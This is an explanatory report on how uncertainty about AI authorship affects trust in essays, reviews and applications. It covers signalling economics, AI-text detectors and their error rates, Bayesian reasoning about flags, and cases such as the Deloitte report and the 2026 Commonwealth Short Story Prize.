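# Uncertainty about AI authorship and trust in assessed human work

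## Why does it matter who did a piece of assessed work?

Assessed work is work that someone judges in order to learn about the person who did it, or to rely on that person's judgment. Examples include student essays, job applications, peer reviews of scientific papers and the ratings that AI companies collect from paid workers. The value of such work depends on its provenance, meaning who or what produced it and by what process. Assessors could once mostly take provenance for granted. Ghostwriters and essay mills existed, but they cost money, and a competent page of prose had usually been written by a competent person. Assessors can no longer assume this because of language models, AI systems that produce text by repeatedly adding a likely next token (a word or piece of a word). Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone can get a competent page in seconds for almost no money.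 Provenance uncertainty is an assessor's inability to say with confidence how much of a work came from a person and how much from an AI.

How much it matters who did a piece of work depends on what the assessor wants. A company that buys a translation of a product manual gets what it paid for if the translation is accurate and reads well, whether a person or a language model produced it. An examiner who sets the same manual as a translation test already has a good translation. The examiner wants to know whether the candidate can translate, and a flawless text from a language model doesn't show that.

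Universities, like examiners, use almost everything students hand in as evidence of what the student can do. They don't need another undergraduate essay on the causes of the First World War for its own sake. Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024), in *Validity matters more than cheating*, treat assessment as how a university certifies to society that a student has achieved particular outcomes.

An editor who sends a paper to reviewers, or an AI developer who asks people which of two answers they prefer, wants independent human judgments. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, lets some of its reviewers use a language model to help them understand a paper and polish their prose. But ICML's *LLM Policy* forbids them to delegate their judgment, which rules out asking a model to list the paper's strengths and weaknesses. If two reviewers paste a paper into the same model and copy its verdict,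 the editor gets one model's assessment twice instead of two independent human ones.

Many works are valuable in themselves and also show what their author can do. A song or a magazine story, for example, also entertains an audience, and Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) point out in *AI and the Market for Signals* that AI output of this kind has market value even when it signals nothing. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote that AI tools have made it much easier to generate papers that solve important open problems but whose authors do not understand them. A correct theorem is valuable whoever proved it, but researchers also meet at the conference to question one another, and an author who does not understand the theorem cannot answer. The committee still evaluates mainly the paper, but it now also requires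 a video in which an author explains the result.

Who did the work matters mainly to assessors who want evidence about a person or want that person's own judgment. It also matters to buyers who cannot check the work themselves. For example, a buyer who does not read Japanese cannot check the translation of a Japanese contract, so they have to decide whether to trust it based on who translated it.

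### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, gave the standard economic account of how an employer can learn about ability from what applicants choose to do. The employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, so it relies on things the applicant has acquired or produced, such as a degree. Spence showed that these can separate able applicants from the rest only if they cost able people less, counting time and mental strain as well as money. If everyone faces the same cost, everyone makes the same choice and the employer cannot tell them apart. An action that reveals ability because it costs able people less is called a costly signal. Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, borrows a version of this condition from evolutionary theory, in which a signal stays reliable only if producing it costs fakers more than it costs honest people.

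Suppose that tailoring a job application to a particular post takes an able worker $5 worth of time and effort, because they understand the post quickly, and takes a less able worker $20 worth. Looking able is worth $10 to either of them, through a better chance of being hired or higher pay. The able worker gains $5 by sending a tailored application, and the less able worker would lose $10. Only able workers send one, so the employer can safely treat it as a mark of ability.

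The application need not be useful in itself for this to work. In Spence's example, education does not make anyone more productive. Workers are worth either 1 or 2 to the employer, and a unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level of education and 1 to everyone else. If that level is between 1 and 2 units, only the more productive workers qualify. If it were below 1 unit, the less productive workers would also find it worthwhile to qualify, and if it were above 2 units, even the more productive workers would not.

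Now suppose that a language model can write the tailored application, and that the cost falls to $1 for everyone. Able and less able workers each gain $9 by sending one, so they all do, and the employer learns nothing about ability from receiving it. If half of the applicants are able, employers will come to treat anyone who sends a tailored application as an average candidate. Being treated as average is still worth $5 more than being taken for less able, so applicants keep spending the $1. Spence also described how a requirement that everyone meets can persist even though it conveys no information, because anyone who skips it alone is worse off. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applied Spence's account to written bids on the platform Freelancer.com, where employers' willingness to pay for tailored bids fell sharply once language models had spread.

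The example is extreme in one respect, because AI removes the whole difference in cost. Suppose AI only narrows the difference, so that a tailored application costs able applicants $4 and less able applicants $5. Both groups would pay that to look able, so the ordinary tailored application stops working as a signal. But an employer could start looking for applications with 2.1 times as much tailoring. These would cost the able $8.40, which is less than the $10 that looking able is worth, and the less able $10.50, which is more. The employer could then tell the two groups apart again, but the able would be spending $8.40 instead of the $5 they spent before AI existed.

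Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, derives a similar result from a full model of applicants, employers and AI providers. Easier imitation raises the standard that able applicants must reach, and the extra effort can outweigh what AI saves them. Applicants in the model can instead offer evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial.

Cetemen and Ozdenoren likewise find that the most able workers may have to work harder once others can buy output from an AI. Their welfare results depend on whether the work itself has market value. In education, where an essay has no buyer, no worker gains from access to AI so long as employers can still tell workers apart. Where the output has market value and AI is cheap enough, everyone gains. Both papers are theoretical and show what follows, under stated assumptions, when work is easy to imitate. The size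 of the effect in any real market would have to be measured.

### Degrees of AI assistance

Asking whether a human or an AI wrote an essay makes sense when a student ordered all of it from a chatbot, but much AI use is less clear-cut. A writer may use a model to correct spelling, smooth a few awkward sentences, translate a finished text or rewrite a rough draft. The model may also supply an outline that the writer fills in, or a full text that the writer then reworks by hand. An example of light use is Stafford's newsletter, which carries a declaration that the words and thoughts are the author's own, but that Google's model Gemini checked the spelling and grammar and answered one technical question.

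Researchers have not agreed where along this range AI writing begins. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, found no consistent definition in the detection literature. One survey they cite counts any text that a machine has produced, modified or extended, which would include a human essay after a grammar check.

Some recent work measures the degree of AI editing instead. *MixDetect* (2026) multiplies how much of a text the AI changed by how heavily it changed those parts. Light changes throughout an essay can therefore get the same score as a drastic rewrite of a few passages, although a teacher might feel quite differently about the two.

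AI editing also changes text differently from AI generation. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) had three models edit 1,000 human-written documents under 31 different instructions, from fixing grammar to reorganising the text, and compared the results with documents that models had written from scratch. The generated documents had a more varied vocabulary than human writing and higher entropy, meaning that they spread their word use more evenly. In the edited documents, variety rose only a little and entropy fell, so editing did not simply give human text a weaker form of the traits found in generated text. This is a problem for detectors, programs that judge from the text alone whether an AI wrote it. In tests reported in *SnapJudge* (2026), one detector designed for AI editing flagged about 8% of passages with the slightest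 polish and 65% of passages with heavy polish.

Counting the words a model changed cannot show who did the thinking. A researcher might write up original results in Portuguese and submit a model's translation, in which the model chose every English word. A student might ask a model for a thesis, three arguments and the likely objections, and then write every sentence by hand. For most academic purposes, the student has delegated more than the researcher.

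Asking whether AI did the part of the work that the assessor wanted to learn about is more useful than asking whether the work is human or AI. A spelling checker, for example, would undermine a spelling test but not a physics exam. Institutions have started to write rules that reflect this distinction. ICML's stricter policy bans language models from reviewing but exempts spelling and grammar checkers, while its looser policy allows AI help with wording but not with critique. STOC requires authors to disclose substantive use of AI but exempts minor copy-editing of their own text.

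### Authorship, quality and rules

People who suspect AI use tend to conflate three doubts: who wrote the work, whether it is any good, and whether someone broke a rule. All three arose in a case from Australia. In December 2024 the government's employment department commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte for independent advice on whether the system behind its welfare-compliance scheme was working as intended. The report appeared in July 2025. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, recounts how Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed a reference to a book that its supposed author had never written. Deloitte's report also cited research papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

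Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released show that the doubts about authorship, quality and rules had different answers. AI had done part of the work. The department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and it accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte stood by its findings and recommendations, while the department wrote that the errors risked undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis. Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and the department asked for the final instalment of A$97,587 back. In October, Deloitte (2025) sent an apology about quality standards and failures of review and oversight that did not mention AI.

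These answers are independent of each other. An invented citation is a fault whether a model or a junior consultant produced it. Failing to disclose the use of AI would have breached Deloitte's policy even if every citation had been correct.

ICML's organisers deliberately separated doubts about rule-breaking from doubts about quality and intent when they rejected 497 papers in 2026. Reviewers attached to those papers had used language models after agreeing not to. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) stated that they were making no judgment about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, requires disclosure of AI use and separately prohibits false or misleading claims, including by authors who used no AI. At STOC, which permits AI, a paper can be correct, important and within the rules while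 the committee remains unsure what its authors understand.

Dawson and colleagues argue that universities should care most about validity, that is, whether an assessor can soundly conclude from a result that the student has the ability being assessed. Cheating damages validity, but so does an exam that a disabled student cannot take on fair terms, even if nobody cheats. A technology that reduces cheating can therefore make an assessment less valid overall if it shuts disabled students out.

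### Two kinds of error

A detector can address only the doubt about authorship, and it can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a human-written text that the detector flags as AI-written, and this error harms the person who did the work. A false negative is an AI-written text that the detector misses, and this error harms the institution and everyone who competed honestly. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it misses.

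A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish false positives, in which a detector flags human work as AI-written, from false negatives, in which it misses AI writing. Geng and Poibeau note that a detector with 85% accuracy is wrong about 15% of the time, and that those errors may include both kinds. One such detector might flag the work of many honest students, while another with the same score might flag almost none of it but miss most of the AI writing. Requiring stronger evidence before each flag usually reduces false positives and increases false negatives.

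The base rate is the share of AI-written texts among all the texts being checked. It does not depend on how good the detector is. Handwritten scripts from a supervised exam have a base rate close to zero, while cover letters for a remote job probably have a high one. A flag from the same detector deserves less trust on the exam scripts, because there are few AI-written scripts to find and many human-written ones to flag by mistake.

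All of these definitions assume a line between human and AI writing. If a student writes an essay and a model then polishes its sentences, an assessor who counts polished work as human would consider a flag on that essay a false positive, while one who counts any machine-altered text as AI would consider it a correct detection.

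## How well can detectors and people recognise AI writing?

Most tests of detectors use texts that either a person or a model wrote alone. The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on such texts, unless someone has tried to disguise the AI writing. Detectors are less reliable on very short passages and on human writing that a model has edited. People's accuracy varies far more than that of the best detectors, from little better than guessing to almost perfect.

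### Scores based on predictability

Some detectors measure how easily a language model could have predicted each word in a text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The committee will meet on", it might give "Monday" a probability of 10% and "window" almost none. The detector records the probability of each token that actually came next, then averages the logarithms of these probabilities. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes this average as the simplest detection method, with a higher value indicating AI text.

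Many detectors calculate a text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. If the model gave every token (a word or part of a word) a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if each token had been chosen from 20 equally likely options. Language models favour likely tokens when they write, so their output tends to have lower perplexity than human writing. The first version of GPTZero, a commercial detector, combined perplexity with burstiness, which is how much the perplexity varies across the text. DetectGPT, a research method, makes many slightly altered copies of a text and checks how far their probability falls below the original's, with a large drop suggesting AI writing.

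But human writing can be predictable too. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, point out that perplexity-based methods fail on human documents that were in a model's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence. Text that a person writes in stock phrases can also have low perplexity. In addition, the detector usually has to estimate perplexity with a different model from the one that may have written the text, because exact probabilities are available only for models that others can run themselves.

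### Classifiers trained on paired texts

A classifier learns from labelled examples to distinguish human writing from AI writing. Emi and Spero, who work for Pangram Labs, explain in a report how the company trained an early version of the Pangram detector, which it sells.

They began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before AI text was common. For each human document in the first training set, they had a language model write a "mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length. For a 150-word, three-star restaurant review, the model had to write another three-star review of the same restaurant in about 150 words. Without this pairing, the classifier might learn to identify AI texts by their length or subject, which would be useless on essays that all answer the same question.

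The first training set held about 360,000 texts. Adding more at random hardly helped, because most were easy to classify. Emi and Spero therefore ran the trained classifier over the large pool of human documents and collected those it wrongly flagged as AI. They generated a mirror for each one, added both texts to the training set and retrained the classifier. They repeated this process until the results stopped improving.

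The false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% on about 4 million human-written documents that the company had kept out of training. These are the company's own figures, and the documents came from the same collections as the training data. The pool held 15 million reviews but only 23,000 pieces of student writing, too few for the search for hard cases.

An AI detector gives a score without reasons that an assessor can check. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that, unlike a plagiarism checker, a detector has no copied source to show.

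### The Epoch AI test

In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, tested the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews* describes the 2026 version as a neural network trained on human and AI text.

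The human sample consisted of 495 passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022, with five from each of 99 authors. It was divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Epoch AI produced the AI passages with three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each author, each model was given five of the author's passages and wrote a new piece in the same style. It also wrote a piece on the same topic from a plain request, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This gave 297 imitations and 297 plain passages.

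| Errors | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plain AI passages missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Imitations missed, of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Imitated blogs missed, of 99 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Imitated fiction missed, of 99 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Imitated science missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

All three detectors caught nearly everything that the models wrote from a plain request. They missed more of the models' imitations, especially in science, where each detector missed about a quarter of the passages or more. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human passages as AI, 16 of them fiction. Pangram and GPTZero can return a "mixed" verdict, which Epoch AI counted as a miss. If mixed verdicts had counted as detections, Pangram would have missed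 6% of the imitations and GPTZero 9%.

A detector that wrongly flags none of 495 human passages could still have a false positive rate of 0.6%. At that rate, it would have a 99.4% chance of judging any one passage correctly, and a chance of 0.994 to the power of 495, or about 5%, of judging all of them correctly. The test can therefore exclude only rates above about 0.6% at 95% confidence. At a university that checks 50,000 human-written essays a year, a rate of 0.6% would mean 300 wrong flags.

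Even this calculation treats the 495 passages as independent, but they came from only 99 people. If a detector that misjudges one of a person's passages misjudges all five, the test amounts to 99 trials and the upper limit rises to about 3%. The correct limit is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

Larger samples allow a tighter limit. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer version, Pangram 4, flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period in which AI text should have been almost absent. By the same reasoning, a false-positive rate above about 0.03% would be unlikely for pages like these. The result agrees with Pangram's own audits, which found a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000, according to Jessica (2026) in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*

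Web pages and the work of established authors may differ from what applicants and students write. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. They counted only high-confidence verdicts of "AI written". GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have played much part.

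### Setting a limit on false positives

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) at the University of Chicago tested the same three commercial detectors, along with an open-source classifier that OpenAI had trained on the output of its 2019 model GPT-2. The 1,992 human-written passages came from news, blogs, novels, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews. Four language models each wrote a set of passages on the same topics and at similar lengths.

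A detector usually gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged as AI-written. Detectors can be compared without choosing a threshold by using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human text. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Across all genres and models, AUROC was at least 0.998 for Pangram, 0.984 for Originality.ai and 0.96 for GPTZero. For the open-source classifier, it ranged from 0.40, which is worse than chance, to 0.78.

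An assessor who has to act on a detector's result still needs a threshold. Jabarian and Imas propose that the institution first choose a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept. It then sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and compares how much AI text the detectors miss.

With a cap of 0.5% on the share of human passages flagged, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of any model's passages, while Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, depending on the model. GPTZero missed every AI passage because it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. It gave nearly every passage a score close to 0 or 1, so it flagged the same 0.7% of human passages across a wide range of thresholds. With the cap at 1%, it missed at most 3% of AI passages.

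A cap on false positives suits institutions that know which mistake they most want to avoid. A university might accept many misses to avoid accusing an innocent student, while a website that filters fake reviews might accept more false positives to catch more fakes. But an institution can only enforce a cap that it has enough data to check. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, which a single mistake would exceed in their set of 1,992 human passages. They set the thresholds on the same passages that they used to measure the errors, which probably makes every detector look somewhat better than it would on new texts.

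The order of the detectors below Pangram depends on the test. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also ranked Pangram first among seven detectors, with a score of 0.982, but put GPTZero (0.909) slightly ahead of Originality.ai (0.897). Originality.ai caught more AI text than GPTZero but also flagged more human text, as it did in Epoch AI's test.

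### Writers using a second language

Much of the distrust of detectors goes back to a small early test. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, but about 5% of the American ones. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

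Liang and colleagues suspected that detectors flagged the TOEFL essays because of their low perplexity, which means that a language model could easily predict their wording. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and constructions, which makes their text more predictable. To test this explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%, even though the essays now contained AI writing. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

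The experiment supports the explanation well, but it used few essays, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. The two groups of writers also differed in more than their first language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) warns that subject matter, the conventions of a discipline and individual habits can affect detector scores in such comparisons.

Later tests of newer detectors have mostly found a much smaller gap between native and non-native writers, or none. Emi and Spero reported that Pangram flagged none of the same 91 TOEFL essays, which they had kept out of its training data, while an updated GPTZero still flagged 7.7%. Pangram also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English and 0.09% of 5,600 by students at Asian universities. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, found a significant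 difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than the 300 words it recommends as a minimum.

Those results come from companies with a commercial interest in them, so independent evidence matters more. In their admissions data, Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who had taken an English test, more often than others. The 61% figure is therefore a poor guide to the best current detectors, but it is still a good reason to ask how any particular detector works and whose writing its makers tested it on.

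### Human readers

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, studied how well people recognise AI writing without a detector. They hired nine native English speakers to judge non-fiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by language models under the same headlines. The readers received no training and never learned which answers were right.

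Four of the nine participants rarely or never used language models for writing. They correctly identified 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they were barely better than guessing. Even so, they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Many took unusual words or a neutral tone as signs of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the opposite was true.

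The other five often used language models to write or edit. On the same articles, they caught 93% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. They looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They judged 300 articles in all, including some that software had paraphrased or rewritten to sound more human. Their majority verdict was wrong once, when they mistook an AI article for a human one.

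Each of these readers was less reliable alone than the panel was. One caught 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that was new at the time, and none of the 30 that had been further disguised. Another, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch that contained Claude's writing. A teacher or editor who works alone is in the same position as one of these readers. The experts were also a selected group, since Russell and colleagues recruited four of them to match a first reader who had done unusually well.

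Professional experience with a type of document seems to help less than frequent use of language models. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely essays were to be AI-written. The officers achieved an AUROC of 0.70, clearly better than chance but far below the commercial detectors. However, Isley and colleagues had to treat GPTZero's classifications as the correct answers, because nobody had observed the applicants writing their essays.

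### A limit on every possible detector

All these results concern particular models, and newer models may be harder to detect. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived an upper limit on how well any detector can perform, which depends on how much human and AI writing overlap.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much a human source and an AI source differ in the texts they are likely to produce. To calculate it, we find the difference between the probability that the human source would produce each possible text and the probability that the AI source would, ignore the signs, add up the differences and halve the sum. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often and 1 if no text could come from both.

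TV is also the largest possible gap between the share of AI texts that a detector catches and the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. If TV is 0.3, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 31% of AI texts. If it accepts a false positive rate of 10%, it can catch at most 40%. Averaging this ceiling over all false positive rates from 0 to 100% gives the bound that Sadasivan and colleagues proved:

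AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between AI and human text is 0.3, a detector's AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755. Even an ideal detector would rate a random AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a random human text only about three times in four.

To conclude from the formula that detection is getting harder, Sadasivan and colleagues have to assume that TV shrinks as models improve. In support, they found that estimated TV fell as model size increased, both among GPT-2 models and in an experiment on artificial data.

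Recent tests weaken that assumption for ordinary AI text. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught every plain AI passage and flagged no human passages, so the TV between the two sources was probably close to 1 for 500-word passages, even though the models were far more capable than GPT-2. A plausible reason is that companies train chatbots to give answers that users like rather than to write as people do, which gives their prose recognisable patterns. The assumption fits deliberate imitation better. Pangram caught 74 of the 99 scientific imitations, which requires a TV of only about 0.75.

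Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an assessor can often collect more text. Suppose that a stylistic feature appears in 65% of AI passages and 35% of human ones, and that nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) for a single passage is then 0.3. Given 25 independent passages from the same source, a detector could flag the source if the feature appears in at least 13. It would catch about 94% of AI sources and wrongly flag about 6% of human ones, so TV for the whole set would be about 0.88.

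Chakraborty and colleagues showed that the total variation distance (TV) for a set of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the set grows, provided the two sources differ. The number of samples a detector needs is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the value for one sample. If that value falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the detector needs about nine times as many samples.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains that the two results don't contradict each other, because Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens when human and AI writing become more alike, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how more evidence can reveal a difference that remains. Chakraborty and colleagues' result helps most in cases such as a social media account with hundreds of posts. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that this result assumes independent samples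 and full knowledge of how both the human and the AI source write. A teacher often has only one essay, and can't assume that the student's other essays were produced the same way. Schnell adds that there is no single human source, since a child in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different prose, so a detector for general use has to work for all kinds of writers.

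### Short texts, disguised texts and mixed authorship

Short texts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence. Jabarian and Imas separately tested passages of under 50 words, the length of many comments, short exam answers and survey responses. False positive rates reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews. GPTZero also missed 13% of Gemini's product reviews and 20% of its restaurant reviews. Originality.ai did not score some of the passages because they were too short.

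Writers who want to avoid detection can also edit AI text by hand or run it through software sold for the purpose. Jabarian and Imas put all their AI passages through one such program. Pangram still missed no more than 5% in any genre, but GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. These results cover one program at one time, and the makers of detectors and disguising software keep responding to each other. Low error rates on plain AI text are therefore weak evidence of how well detectors catch the people who try hardest to hide their use of it.

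Mixed authorship is harder to test because there is no agreed right answer. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested detectors on human texts that language models had polished to different degrees. After the slightest level of polish by one small model, GPTZero classed 65% of the texts as AI and Pangram 43%, although most detectors in the study rarely flagged the same kind of text before editing. The low rate for slight polish in *SnapJudge* suggests that newer detectors that measure the degree of editing may do better.

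Mixed authorship may also help explain why detectors that agree on test sets disagree about published writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 490 of the articles labelled human, but classed 108 of those labelled AI as human. The comparison cannot show which detector was right about those 108, because the researchers had no independent record of how the articles were written.

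## What does a detector's flag prove about one writer?

A flag raises the probability that an AI wrote a text. The new probability depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of checked texts that are AI-written. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, calculates it from these rates.

### How the base rate changes the meaning of a flag

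Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector that catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 200 of the essays, the detector flags 180 of those and 8 of the 800 human ones. So 8 of the 188 flags, or about 4%, are wrong.

If AI wrote only 20 of the essays, the detector catches 18 of them. It also flags about 10 of the 980 human essays (9.8 on average), so about 35% of its flags are wrong.

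A false positive rate of 1% means that the detector flags 1% of honest essays. People often misread it as a 1% chance that a flagged student is innocent. That chance is the share of flagged essays that are honest, which here is 35%.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (share of AI texts flagged ÷ share of human texts flagged)

With 20 AI essays and 980 human ones, the odds that an essay is AI-written are 1 to 49 before any flag. The detector flags 90% of AI texts and 1% of human texts, so a flag multiplies those odds by 90. They become 90 to 49, a probability of 65%.

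If the false positive rate is instead 1 in 10,000, roughly what Pangram's own audits found, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 9,000. The expected number of wrong flags falls from 9.8 to about 0.1, and only about 0.5% of flags are wrong. Low base rates are therefore a serious objection to a detector with a 1% false positive rate, but a much weaker one to a detector with a rate of 1 in 10,000. A flag from the second detector would be as likely to be wrong as right only if about one text in 9,000 were AI-written.

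### Why an average may not fit one writer

A false positive rate is an average over many writers. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every writer faces the same small risk. It could also mean that the detector never wrongly flags 99% of writers, but wrongly flags 1% of what the remaining writers produce. For someone in the smaller group, at the university where 2% of essays are AI-written, a flag would again have a 35% chance of being wrong.

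An assessor who knows nothing about a writer can still reasonably start from the average, but can learn more by running the detector on other work the same person wrote under supervision or before ChatGPT existed. If the detector flags this other work too, the writer's own style is probably the cause. If it doesn't, that explanation becomes less likely, provided that this other work is of the same kind and the detector's makers did not train on it.

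False positive rates also differ between genres. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai's rate was 4% overall, but nearly 10% for fiction and about 1% for everything else. A magazine that used the overall figure to judge a short story would underestimate the risk of a false positive by more than half.

A detector's result can also depend on which excerpt is tested. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the American essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) recounts how a reader accused him of having used AI in a year-old post. Pangram classified a section of about 300 words as 100% AI-written, with high confidence. When he entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram classified it as 100% human, also with high confidence. When he cut the 300 words into smaller pieces, Pangram labeled those human too. He also found that he could get AI text past Pangram by placing it inside human text, and get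 human text flagged by placing it inside AI text.

DeBoer says that he wrote every word. If so, the verdict on the excerpt was a false positive. Even if he didn't, Pangram made a mistake, because the two verdicts cannot both be right. He also points out that many people misread the percentage. It is Pangram's estimate of how much of the text is AI-written, and the program reports its confidence separately.

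An accuser who can choose which excerpt to test has many chances to get a flag. A writer with 200 essays of 5,000 words has published more than 3,000 passages of 300 words. Even if the detector's false positive rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of them is more than a quarter, assuming the passages are independent. A flag on a passage found by searching a writer's archive is therefore much weaker evidence than a flag on a text chosen in advance.

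Running a second detector helps less than it seems to if it repeats the first one's mistakes. The university in the earlier example, with 20 AI essays, could act only when a second detector with the same error rates agrees with the first. The share of wrong flags would fall from 35% to under 1% if the two detectors made their mistakes independently, but only to 23% if the second repeated half of the first one's false positives.

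Detectors tend to make the same mistakes because they respond to similar features of a text. In the 2023 test by Liang and colleagues, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays by non-native speakers. If their errors had been independent, all seven should have agreed on about 3 essays at most.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

Two literary prizes faced these problems in 2026. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is free to enter, and its judges do not know who wrote the stories. It received 7,806 entries that year, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). In mid-May the literary magazine Granta published the five regional winners on its website, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad.

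Readers soon objected to the story's metaphors and sentence patterns. On 18 May Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, posted that the story looked entirely AI-generated. According to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*, he had run it through Pangram on a hunch, and Pangram had flagged all of it. Others then ran the prize's past winners through Pangram. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that, of all the winners since 2012, Pangram flagged at least some AI use in stories by three writers, including Nazir.

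Nazir denied using AI. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) cites his explanation that chronic health conditions keep him from typing at a desk for long, so he dictates to speech-to-text software and does little editing by keyboard. He told reporters that the story went through six or seven drafts and argued that detectors wrongly flag highly polished human prose.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first relied on the writers' word. Its director-general, Farook (2026), wrote in a 19 May statement, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, that the foundation did not put unpublished fiction into AI checkers because of concerns about consent and ownership. All the shortlisted writers had told the foundation that they had used no AI. She wrote that the prize had to operate "on the principle of trust" until a reliable detection method existed.

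Granta's staff asked the chatbot Claude whether the story was AI-generated. Claude answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", although two passages had the kind of odd, specific detail that models rarely produce unprompted. Rausing (2026), Granta's publisher, quoted this in a statement, but added that such a verdict might reflect AI bias and that "perhaps we never will know". Claude's answer was weaker evidence than Pangram's flag, because researchers have measured Pangram's error rates and Rausing gave none for Claude. Without them, nobody can say how much Claude's answer should change the odds that the story was AI-generated.

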